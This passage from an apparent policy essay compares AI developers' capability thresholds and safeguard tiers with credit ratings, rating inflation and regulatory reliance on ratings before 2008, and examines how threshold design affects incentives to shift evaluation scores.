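| Testing weakly | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests had left out basic techniques | No evidence that it was |
| Not declaring a threshold crossed | Anthropic has said that its old policy encouraged this | No developer has admitted doing it |
| Redefining a threshold | Anthropic replaced two research thresholds with one in February 2026 | Possibly |
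| Dropping a requirement | Anthropic turned its higher security standard into advice for the industry | Yes, in part, by its own account |
| Accepting the tier despite doubt | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | The opposite of the prediction |

The second row comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly by saying that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed. Anthropic's own description of this bad incentive is good evidence that it existed but weaker evidence that anyone acted on it, particularly because the company was using it to argue for a change it wanted.

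The lower of the two old research thresholds applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only a version of the upper threshold and dropped this requirement, though Williams and Freund note that the company's Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. A developer that wanted to avoid the requirement would make this change, but so would one that had found the lower threshold hard to measure.

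A developer may also rewrite its framework to make it stricter. In August, just as Astra approached the Critical tier, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. The changes it described would extend safeguards across more of the training process, although the timing looks suspicious at first. Outsiders can judge a revision better by checking which models would have needed fewer safeguards under the new text than by its timing.

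Some ways of avoiding a tier are welcome. A company that borrows less to protect its grade becomes safer. An AI developer could likewise keep a model below a biology threshold by removing dangerous material from its training data. Thresholds should be designed to encourage this and discourage weak testing, but both approaches produce a lower score, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

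### Requirements that one company cannot meet

The incentive is greatest when a tier requires something the developer can't do. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its existing ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of RAND's level 5 for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable governments. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

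Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time its models reached those levels. Instead, ambiguous test results weakened its case for action, and American policy moved toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of its own policy.

Williams and Freund describe three options that Anthropic had. It could pause as it had committed to do, which it believed would put less careful developers in the lead. It could keep the commitment but use an escape clause, which in later versions allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. That would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund think the third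 option was the best, although they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Their criticism of what replaced it is also persuasive. Anthropic could have made more promises it could keep alone, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. A developer that can't meet a requirement alone can replace it with the strongest version it can meet, and state what help it would need to do the rest.

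This suggests that before adopting a requirement for a tier, the designer should ask what the developer would do if a model crossed the threshold next month. If the developer would rewrite the policy, the requirement gives outsiders a false idea of how much protection they can expect.

### A cliff and a ramp compared

Increasing safeguards gradually can avoid cliffs, at least in principle. Suppose a test of dangerous capability gives scores from 0 to 100, and safeguards cost 20 units for a model that scores 50 or more and nothing for a model below that. A developer whose model scores 50.5 saves all 20 units by lowering the score one point. If the safeguards and their cost instead rose steadily from nothing at a score of 40 to 20 units at 60, the same change would reduce the cost from 10.5 to 9.5 units, a saving of only 1 unit.

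Shifting a score also has costs, such as the risk that a tester will complain publicly. Suppose a shift of x points costs the developer x² units. With a cliff, a shift is worthwhile whenever x² is less than 20, so developers will shift any model that is up to about 4.5 points above the line. On the ramp, a shift saves x units and costs x², and the best choice for nearly every model in the band is half a point. If there is one model at each point on the scale, spread evenly, the totals are:

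| | Cliff | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Models shifted | About 4.5 | About 20 |
| Average shift | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| All shifts added together | 10 points | 10 points |
| Safeguards lost, measured by their cost | 89 units | 10 units |

The ramp makes manipulation less harmful but doesn't reduce the total amount. In this model the total is the same for a ramp of any reasonable width, because on a gentler slope more developers shift their scores, but each by less. With a cliff, the few AI models just above the line lose all their safeguards, whereas on the ramp each model loses about a fortieth of the full set. Honest errors also matter less on the ramp. A test that is wrong by 3 points changes the cost by 3 units there, but can change it by 20 at the cliff.

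American insurance regulators have built something like this ramp. Nadel and Warren (2020), in *COVID-19 and Proposed NAIC Risk-Based Capital Factors*, examined a proposed new schedule of capital charges in April 2020, when they expected many downgrades. Under the old schedule, a life insurer's basic charge rose from about 1.3 percent of a bond's value just above the investment-grade line to about 4.5 percent just below it. The schedule that regulators adopted in 2021 has a separate charge for almost every notch, and the charge now rises from about 2.2 to 3.2 percent across the same line. The charge still rises steeply with risk, but falling one notch across the line now increases it by about half instead of more than tripling it.

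AI safeguards are harder to divide than capital. A developer can monitor half of a model's work, but a half-secure system may barely protect the model's weights, since a thief will look for the weakest point. A practical ramp would therefore rise in steps, with monitoring starting at one score, limits on access at another and stronger protection for the weights at a third. If the full cost of 20 is split into four equal steps, a small change in the score can save the developer at most 5.

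The position of the ramp matters too. If serious danger begins at 50, a ramp from 40 to 60 leaves a model at 50 with only half its safeguards. A ramp from 30 to 50 avoids this, but the 20 models in that band will carry safeguards costing 200 units in total, though none of them is seriously dangerous yet. The case for a ramp is strongest where danger rises gradually. But a model needs the full set of safeguards before it gains a capability that suddenly lets a novice finish a weapon.

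### Buffers and safeguards built in advance

A buffer applies the whole set of safeguards at a score some distance below the dangerous level. In the example, all 20 units could start at 40 instead of 50. Safeguards for the ten models between those scores would total 200 units, the same as for the ramp from 30 to 50. There would still be a cliff, and developers would still shift scores by up to 4.5 points to avoid it, but the models that avoided the safeguards this way would have true scores below 45 and so would not yet be seriously dangerous. A buffer is therefore useful when safeguards can't be divided. It fails if people decide the lower threshold is overcautious and ignore it.

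Insurers that avoid bonds near a rating cutoff and companies that borrow less when close to a downgrade size their buffers according to their own losses. An AI developer that did the same would ignore most of the harm to other people when setting its buffer, so a framework has reason to require a larger one than the developer would choose.

Building safeguards in advance reduces the cliff effect. Suppose 15 of the 20 units are one-time engineering work and 5 are running costs. A developer that has already done the engineering saves only 5 units by staying below the line, and will shift a score by at most 2.2 points, about half as far as before. OpenAI set out the safeguards, expert advice and security controls it was preparing for the High tier in biology in June 2025, before it had treated any model as High in that area. When ChatGPT agent reached that tier the next month, much of the work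 was under way. With Astra, OpenAI had to move work into secure environments after the notice, which is partly why so much of that work stopped.

A cliff can encourage early preparation. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because it had to have ASL-3 safeguards ready before it could release a model that needed them. Requirements that rose gradually would have put less pressure on the company at any one moment. The cliff's benefit depends on staff believing that the requirement is firm and that they can meet it in time.

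Developers can't pay some costs early, because monitoring uses computing power for as long as the model runs and access limits continue to turn away customers. Safeguards that have never operated on a capable model may also fail when they are first needed.

### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a boundary with a definite consequence, such as a rule that a developer will stop training a Critical model until it has certain safeguards. Outsiders can ask whether the model crossed the line and whether training stopped. With a ramp, they would have to judge whether a developer with a score of 50 had 50 percent of the safeguards. A developer might also do slightly less each year without ever doing anything obviously wrong. The half-point shifts in the example are less harmful than large ones but much harder to detect.

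Bright lines also make promises riskier to break. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause put more of its reputation at risk, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because companies are reluctant to give up revenue. They doubt that a report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies a release would cause the same reaction. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the escape clause meant that the promise was never absolute.

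Credit history gives some support to both sides. The investment-grade line lasted for decades because it was simple enough to use in thousands of contracts without negotiating its meaning each time. That simplicity also meant that many investors wanted to sell at once when a bond fell below it. A bright line in AI would cause less of this, because there are few developers and no crowd of investors who must act together. The main danger in AI is that one company has a great deal to gain from a small change in its own test result.

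A framework can combine gradual safeguards with a fixed threshold. Monitoring, access limits and security can tighten in steps as a model approaches the threshold, so that most of the safeguards are already in place when it gets there. Crossing the threshold can then trigger a few definite duties, such as notifying a regulator and publishing the evidence, which are easy to verify and light enough that developers have little reason to avoid them. A duty to pause can't be phased in this way. It needs a clear threshold, and it will tempt developers to stay below that threshold however well the other safeguards are designed. The developer's own claim about which side of the threshold a model is on should therefore count least when the rule requires a pause.

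## What regulatory reliance on ratings did before 2008

Crossing the investment-grade line has large consequences partly because laws refer to it. Regulatory reliance is the use of private ratings in law to decide what someone may do or must hold. American regulators began relying on bond ratings in the 1930s. By 2008, ratings helped determine how much capital banks, brokers and insurers had to hold, and what money market funds could buy. Many critics blame this reliance for the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis, but the evidence supports some parts of that claim much better than others.

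### How ratings entered the law

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, traces regulatory reliance on ratings to 1930, when the Federal Reserve Banks began using them to examine banks' bond holdings. The first formal rule followed in September 1931, while bond prices were collapsing. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or better at what they had paid, but made them write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. A bank that had paid $100 for a bond now trading at $70 could still value it at $100 if its rating was high enough.

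In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and prohibited banks from buying "distinctly and predominantly speculative" bonds. The ruling referred banks to the agencies' rating manuals for the meaning of that phrase and, in doubtful cases, required at least two manuals to support a purchase. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Bankers objected that the agencies' record did not justify such authority. In May the Comptroller said in a speech that he had never intended to hand responsibility for banks' investments to the agencies, but the ruling had already given borrowers a new reason to want a grade. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after they went on sale, and borrowers now needed to know the grade beforehand.

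Little changed between 1940 and the early 1970s. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a revision to its capital rule for brokers, and it adopted the revision in 1975. When a broker calculates its capital, it deducts a percentage of each asset's market value, called a haircut, in case the price falls. The revised rule allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with good ratings. To keep brokers from relying on an agency that would rate any bond highly, the SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It did not define the term and admitted few newcomers. White, an economist who testified to the Senate in 2009, called this a barrier to entry and noted that only Moody's, S&P and Fitch still had the status at the end of 2000.

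Other regulators adopted the category. By the late 1990s, Partnoy found more than 1,000 references to it in a legal database of securities regulation alone. State insurance regulators sorted bonds into six classes by grade and set a capital charge for each.

In November 2001, American banking regulators extended the approach to securitizations. In a securitization, a bank pools loans and sells securities, or tranches, whose holders absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first losses and the senior tranche takes the last. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), the capital a bank had to hold against a tranche depended on its grade:

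| Grade of the tranche | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| A | 50% | $4 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 |
| BB | 200% | $16 |

A bank that kept the most junior stake in its own securitization had to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of that stake.

The rule was consistent with a draft of Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision completed in 2004. Basel II made ratings part of the standard method for calculating required capital for corporate loans as well as securitizations. European banks began applying it in 2007, but the American version for the largest banks took effect only in April 2008. Basel II therefore explains little of what American banks did during the mortgage boom, except where they were preparing for it.

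### The capital arithmetic

The amount of capital a bank needed for an asset was

capital = value × risk weight × 8%

Ordinary home mortgages had a risk weight of 50 percent, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of them. If the bank exchanged the loans for AAA securities backed by the same kind of loans, the weight fell to 20 percent and the required capital to $1.60. The bank could then hold $250 of AAA securities with the same $4 of capital.

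This could lead a bank to prefer the asset that earned less. Suppose mortgages earn 1 percentage point more than the bank pays for its funds, and AAA securities earn half a point more. Per $100, the mortgages bring in $1 on $4 of capital, a return of 25 percent. The securities bring in 50 cents on $1.60 of capital, a return of 31 percent.

The comparison between $4 and $1.60 leaves out the riskier tranches. Here is an invented deal in which $100 of mortgages become five tranches, and one bank keeps them all:

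| Tranche | Value | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $80 | $1.28 |
| AA | $8 | $0.13 |
| A | $5 | $0.20 |
| BBB | $4 | $0.32 |
| Junior stake, unrated | $3 | $3.00 |
| Total | $100 | $4.93 |

A bank that keeps the risky tranches needs more capital than it did for the original loans. It lowers its capital requirement only if it sells those tranches, preferably to investors the rules don't cover. If the AAA grade on the tranches it keeps is accurate, the lower requirement is justified, because the bank has sold most of the risk. If the grade is too high, the bank has kept risk that its capital doesn't reflect.

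Repackaging could reduce required capital further. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a securitization of bonds or loans, and before 2008 many CDOs held the BBB tranches of mortgage deals. A bank that owned $100 of those tranches directly needed $8 of capital. If a CDO turned them into $75 of AAA securities and $25 of riskier ones, a bank that bought the AAA securities needed $1.20 of capital.

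American banks also had to hold core capital of at least 3 or 4 percent of their total assets, regardless of risk weights, so a bank holding only AAA securities could not have operated with $1.60 of capital per $100 of assets. The capital saving mattered most to banks with many heavily weighted loans, because adding AAA securities lowered their average risk weight.

### Selling a regulatory license

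If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, needing $2.40 less capital per $100 of securities saves it 24 cents a year, or $2.4 million a year on $1 billion of securities. Buyers will accept a slightly lower yield to get this saving, so issuers borrow more cheaply. Issuers can therefore afford to pay an agency for the grade that makes the saving possible, even if no one learns anything from the grade.

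When regulations require ratings, agencies sell what Partnoy calls a regulatory license. He illustrates this with an imaginary company that certifies meat. While shoppers are free to ignore its seal, the company has to be accurate, because certifying a few bad steaks would ruin its reputation. Then the government bans meat without a seal and approves only a few certifiers. Sellers now need a seal whether or not shoppers trust it, so the approved companies can charge more and pass poorer meat, as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval.

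Partnoy uses this idea to explain why agencies prospered in the 1930s and again after 1973, when, in his view, their ratings were becoming less informative. Both periods followed new rules that depended on ratings. European companies, which faced few such rules, often did without a rating, and S&P rated only 35 British companies in 1989. Partnoy also cites a 1995 speech in which Thomas McGuire, then an executive at Moody's, said that an agency could sell insurers an inflated rating on a junk bond without losing credibility, because "there is no one to be misled". The insurers knew how risky the bond was and wanted the lower capital charge. The rules protected Moody's, which makes McGuire's remark striking, though Partnoy suspects that the company expected to beat its rivals without them.

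The timing fits other explanations too. Investors who had just lived through the defaults of the early 1930s had more reason to want an analyst's opinion, with or without a rule. The 1930s rules named no agencies, so they did not protect any agency from competition, as Partnoy acknowledges. His claim that grades are valuable because of the license and not because of their information is too strong, since a grade that acts as a license can also be informative. Prices moved when Moody's split its grades in 1982, and its railroad grades of 1909 affected trading before any regulator used them.

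### When reliance improves grades and when it ruins them

Opp, Opp and Harris modeled this argument in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In their model, rules that favor highly rated securities always increase the number of them, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the rating agency stops gathering information and helps issuers get around the rules.

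A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both can happen. An agency is considering 100 securities, half of them good. A good security is worth 10 more to investors than it costs to create, and a bad one is worth 30 less. Finding out which kind a security is costs the agency 6. The rules give holders of a highly rated security a benefit of y. Investors understand what the agency is doing, and the agency can charge issuers the whole gain.

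If the agency investigates and gives the high grade only to good securities, it earns

50 × (10 + y) − 100 × 6 = 50y − 100

If it investigates nothing and gives every security the high grade, it earns

50 × (10 + y) + 50 × (−30 + y) = 100y − 1,000

| Regulatory benefit, y | Profit from investigating | Profit from high grades for all | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −1,000 | Rates nothing |
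| 5 | 150 | −500 | Investigates |
| 10 | 400 | 0 | Investigates |
| 20 | 900 | 1,000 | Gives everything the high grade |

With no regulatory benefit, the information is worth less than it costs to produce. A benefit between 2 and 18 pays for research that nobody would otherwise have done. Above 18, the benefit is so large that the agency earns more by giving every issuer the favorable rating. Investors then knowingly buy bad securities because the rules reward them for it, and the losses fall on the people the rules were meant to protect, such as depositors and taxpayers.

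Complexity lowers the point at which grades stop being informative. If an investigation costs 9 instead of 6, the agency investigates only when y is between 8 and 12. Under the same rules, grades could stop being informative for complicated securities while remaining informative for ordinary companies. Cornaggia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared A-rated companies with A-rated structured finance, though differences in fees and in the quality of the agencies' models could also have produced that gap.

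### Evidence that rules made high grades valuable

The cleanest evidence for a regulatory license comes from the SEC's recognition of a fourth agency, the Canadian company Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, compared bond yields before and after. Recognition revealed nothing new about the borrowers, because DBRS had already rated them, but it allowed those ratings to count under the rules. Yields then moved in the direction the DBRS ratings implied. A company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS rated it higher than the other agencies did.

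Official recognition of DBRS affected yields mainly for bonds that DBRS graded higher than the other agencies did. That fits rules under which one or two good grades are enough to qualify a bond, so an extra bad grade does little harm. If recognition had instead persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, a lower DBRS grade should have raised yields about as much as a higher one reduced them.

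A change to the rules for money market funds had an even larger effect on one group of borrowers. These funds buy commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. After several defaults, the SEC proposed in 1990 that a fund should keep no more than 5 percent of its assets in paper with second-tier grades, and the limit took effect in 1991. Partnoy reports the results of a study by the Federal Reserve economists Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post:

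| Date | Funds' holdings of second-tier paper | Share of fund assets |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1989 | $24.7 billion | 8.22% |
| First half of 1990 | $13.8 billion | 4.24% |
| December 1990 | $6.0 billion | 1.30% |
| December 1991 | $0.02 billion | 0.01% |

The extra yield on second-tier paper over first-tier paper rose from 0.21 percentage points in June 1990 to 0.47 in February 1991. The recession and the defaults probably caused some of this increase. The funds also cut their holdings of second-tier paper far below the 5 percent that the rule allowed, perhaps because they feared bad publicity, so the limit alone can't explain the full reduction.

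Moreau (2007) covers a longer period and finds that ratings explained more of the variation in bond yields after each of two waves of ratings-based rules began, one in the 1930s and the other in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence than the DBRS case because the Depression and the oil shocks occurred in the same decades.

In preliminary work, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011, *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*) found that ratings were strongly related to the prices of mortgage securities, even among securities with similar features and similar loans. Those same differences in rating were much less useful for predicting defaults. Investors therefore seem to have paid more for a rating than its information justified, perhaps because it lowered their capital charges or because they trusted the agencies too much.

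### Buying the riskiest bonds within a class

Rules that treat a range of grades alike also affect what investors buy within that range. Under the American insurance rules, every bond rated from A-minus to AAA was in the top class and had the same capital charge. An insurer could therefore buy a bond in that class that paid 5.8 percent instead of a safer one that paid 5 percent without needing more capital.

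Becker and Ivashina (2013), in the working paper *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (published in a journal in 2015), found that insurers respond as this predicts. Insurers prefer highly rated bonds overall, but among bonds with the same rating they tend to hold the ones with higher yields and more expensive default insurance. When investment-grade bonds were divided into quarters by yield, insurers owned 72 percent of institutional holdings in the safest quarter and 88 percent in the riskiest, according to a summary of the same title. The bonds they bought did no better afterward than other bonds, but were more volatile and more exposed to downturns.

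Insurers' tilt toward higher-yielding bonds was stronger among those whose capital was closest to the regulatory minimum, as we would expect if the rules, and not just a preference for yield, caused it. The tilt was also stronger in economic expansions and in companies with poor corporate governance, so the rules were not the only cause. This pattern need not conflict with Nikolova's evidence that some insurers avoid bonds just above the investment-grade line, because an insurer can avoid BBB-minus bonds and still pick the highest-yielding bonds rated A.

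By analogy, if a law imposed the same duties on every AI model in a tier, developers would have a reason to build models near the top of the tier to get the most capability for the same burden, though nobody has tested this.

### Evidence that agencies inflated grades

There is strong evidence that agencies gave high grades to too many mortgage securities and CDOs, although this doesn't follow just from rules making high grades valuable. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the 2011 final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. More than 80 percent of AAA securities from CDOs built on mortgage bonds eventually fell below investment grade.

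Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared an agency's decisions with its own model. This is a stricter test than counting downgrades after a crash, which don't prove that the grades were unreasonable beforehand. They studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. In the working-paper version, they report that the AAA part of a CDO was on average 12.1 percent larger than the agency's model implied it could be.

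Griffin and Tang found that factors that can justify overruling a model, such as a manager's excellent record, explained little of the adjustments. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, as one would expect if the agency was aiming for a size the issuer wanted. CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

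The evidence on ordinary mortgage deals is more mixed. In *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) examined securities issued from 2001 to 2007 and backed by subprime loans or by Alt-A loans, which fall between subprime and prime. Deals with riskier mortgages had a smaller share of highly rated securities, so the agencies were taking risk into account. But for mortgages of a given risk, rating standards loosened progressively from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. Throughout the period, deals performed worse than their ratings implied if many of their loans had little proof of the borrower's income, or if a simple model would have flagged them as risky. The agencies could have seen both warning signs when they assigned the ratings.

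None of this shows that regulatory reliance caused rating standards to fall between 2005 and 2007. The 20 percent weight took effect in 2002 and did not change in those years, so it can't by itself explain the decline. Competition for fees is a plausible alternative explanation. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their CDO ratings upward when a competitor had more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid more for tranches with both ratings.

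Agencies may also have favored large issuers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that during the boom, yield spreads on large issuers' mortgage-security tranches were about 10 percent wider than on similarly rated tranches from small issuers, according to HousingWire. Investors seem to have suspected favoritism and demanded higher yields to compensate, though not nearly high enough. The issuer-pays model would have created this conflict of interest even if no law had mentioned ratings, but rules that made a AAA grade more valuable would have made it worse.

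*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* is the most direct test of the regulatory explanation. It compared companies that received the same grade before and after 1975, when the SEC gave a few agencies official status. Those graded afterward were more likely to default or be downgraded. This is good evidence for Partnoy's view, but it rests on one event, which happened close to the agencies' switch to charging issuers and was followed by years of high inflation and deep recessions.

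The later history of corporate ratings suggests that regulatory reliance does not always inflate grades. Rules based on ratings multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s, but neither Baghai and colleagues nor their critics found that standards loosened. They disagree only about whether standards became stricter or stayed about the same.

### How much AAA mortgage securities lost

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) followed private American mortgage securities, those without a guarantee from a government agency, through 2013. AAA securities lost 2.3 percent of their value in total, and a small share of securities accounted for most of the losses. These results challenge the belief that AAA mortgage securities were mostly bad investments. Losses on securities of all grades came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 percent, according to NBER's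 *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018). Subprime AAA securities did best, losing 0.42 percent compared with 2.2 percent for AAA securities backed by prime loans, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog.

Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest, although they accept that even 0.42 percent is a lot for that grade. How modest it was depends on what AAA is supposed to mean. Moody's had a table of benchmark losses for each of its grades, which an appendix to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report, covers. Over ten years, the benchmarks include:

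| Moody's grade | S&P equivalent | Expected loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | 0.0055% |
| A1 | A-plus | 0.385% |
| Baa2 | BBB | 1.98% |
| Baa3 | BBB-minus | 3.355% |

By this standard, the AAA mortgage securities as a group performed like bonds near the bottom of investment grade, and the subprime ones among them performed like bonds rated about A-plus. But the benchmarks are averages over good and bad decades, and this decade was very bad. If AAA mortgage securities lost 2.3 percent in a crash like this and nothing otherwise, the chance of such a crash in any decade would have to be about one in 400 for their average loss to match the AAA benchmark. For the subprime securities, it would have to be one in 76. Since the Great Depression had begun less than eighty years earlier, one in 76 is optimistic, and one in 400 is much harder to defend.

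Losses were also low partly because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and the government helped many borrowers keep their homes. Without that help, more borrowers would probably have defaulted. The figures also leave out CDOs, whose losses were far worse. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had written down about $93 billion on CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities.

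Regulatory reliance on ratings may have contributed to the crisis even though eventual losses were small, because a downgrade could hurt a bank even if the security later paid in full. Under the 2001 rule, a bank needed $160 million of capital to hold $10 billion of AAA securities. A downgrade to BB increased the requirement to $1.6 billion, and the bank had to raise the difference or make the kind of forced sale that insurers make after downgrades. Ospina and Uhlig's evidence weakens the claim that greatly inflated ratings caused large losses on ordinary AAA mortgage securities, but it doesn't test whether rules tied to those ratings made the panic worse.

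### Honest mistakes about defaults

Agencies could also have overrated these securities without the influence of regulation or a wish to please issuers. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue that most structured securities could have earned high grades only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of how often loans default and how often they default together.

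Suppose two loans each have a 10 percent chance of default, and a senior security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. It rises to 5.5 percent if the defaults have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 percent if the loans always default together. Each loan is equally risky in all three cases, but the risk of the senior security varies tenfold. Someone who has seen only years of rising house prices has little basis for choosing among these figures.

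Each layer of repackaging magnifies the error. Take pools of ten loans with independent defaults, and suppose a security loses money only if at least three loans in its pool default. Then put ten of these securities into a CDO whose senior security loses money only if at least three of them do. This is what happens if loans turn out to be twice as risky as the agency thought:

| | Chance of a loss, as estimated | Chance of a loss, in fact |
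|---|---|---|
| Each loan | 5% | 10% |
| Security backed by ten loans | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Security backed by ten such securities | 0.017% | 2.9% |

Doubling the risk of the loans multiplies the risk of the CDO security by more than 150, and correlated defaults would raise it further. A moderate mistake about mortgages could thus become a very large one about CDOs. This matches the contrast between mortgage securities and CDOs after 2007. Such a mistake also helps explain why banks kept so many AAA CDO securities. A bank that knew the ratings were a sham might have held some to save capital, but would hardly have wanted to risk its survival on them.

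A flawed model or a mistake about correlation doesn't explain two of the findings on inflated grades. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied made adjustments to its own model's output, nearly always in the issuer's favor, and deals with obviously risky loans did worse than others with the same grades. Reliance and error can also reinforce each other, since an agency whose customers need a license more than an accurate forecast has less reason to look for mistakes that favor them.

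### Which causal claims hold up

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules made a high grade worth money apart from its information | Strong | Yields moved after DBRS was recognized, with no news about borrowers |
| Rules pushed regulated investors toward the riskiest assets in a class | Strong for insurers | The tilt was greater where capital rules were tighter |
| Agencies gave many CDOs higher grades than their own models supported | Strong | Direct comparison of models and grades |
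| Rules encouraged banks to hold AAA mortgage securities | Moderate | The incentive is plain, but no study cited here isolates its effect |
| Rules caused agencies to inflate grades | Moderate at best | The 1975 comparison supports it, while later corporate ratings do not |
| Reliance on ratings was the main cause of the 2008 crisis | Weak | Housing losses, short-term borrowing and model error could have produced a crisis anyway |

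The disputed claims depend on what would have happened if the same securities had existed but no rule had mentioned their ratings. Researchers have no close comparison for the mortgage boom, because the capital rules applied throughout it. Low interest rates, competition among agencies and faith in house prices all encouraged high ratings in the same years.

Partnoy later gave a broader account in *The Role of Ratings*, slides for a conference on the credit turmoil of 2007–08. He blamed a dependence on ratings that was partly regulatory and partly behavioral. Investors had become used to relying on ratings instead of their own analysis, even where no law required it. Removing ratings from the law would end the regulatory license, but investors might still rely on them.

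## Deciding who assigns AI tiers and how law should use them

How safely a law can rely on a grade depends partly on who assigns it. Credit rating agencies are separate companies from the borrowers they grade, while AI developers mostly assign their own tiers. Research on how rating agencies are paid and how they compete therefore describes a milder conflict of interest than the one AI developers have.

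### Who pays for the grade

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward there was no difference. If borrowers had become safer, Moody's ratings would have risen too.

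S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered yields by roughly 0.1 percentage points. This effect is small, and a higher rating isn't always less accurate. A borrower may share more private information with an agency it has a contract with, and there is some evidence that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid.

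Competition is often proposed as a way to keep rating agencies honest. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this idea in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, compared with 2.2 times when it was high.

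Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that Fitch's growth was not concentrated where default was hard to predict. Their finding about higher ratings is less secure, because later work that controls for hidden differences between industries found no link between Fitch's share and rating levels. The quality of insurance company ratings improved when a new rating agency challenged a monopoly.

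Reputation could explain why competition does harm. Suppose an agency earns a profit of π a year, discounts the future at a rate r, and would gain g by inflating a grade. If inflation carries a probability q of losing all future business, honesty pays when

q × π / r > g

With π at $10 million, r at 10 percent, q at 30 percent and g at $20 million, the agency's expected loss from inflating ratings is $30 million. That exceeds the $20 million gain, so the agency stays honest. If a competitor halves the agency's profit, the expected loss falls to $15 million and inflating ratings becomes profitable.

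Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add that issuers can shop for ratings. If each agency has a 30 percent chance of overrating a security by honest mistake, independently of the others, an issuer that consults three and publishes the best result has a 66 percent chance of getting an inflated grade. In their model, competition can therefore make the market less efficient. They recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies be required to disclose every rating they produce.

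AI developers who assign their own tiers don't need to shop for a favorable one. They can gain a lot from a low tier, and events are unlikely to expose a mistake, so the formula gives little reason to expect reputation alone to keep them honest. Shopping becomes a concern once developers can choose among outside evaluators and decide which results to publish.

### Outside reviews in 2026

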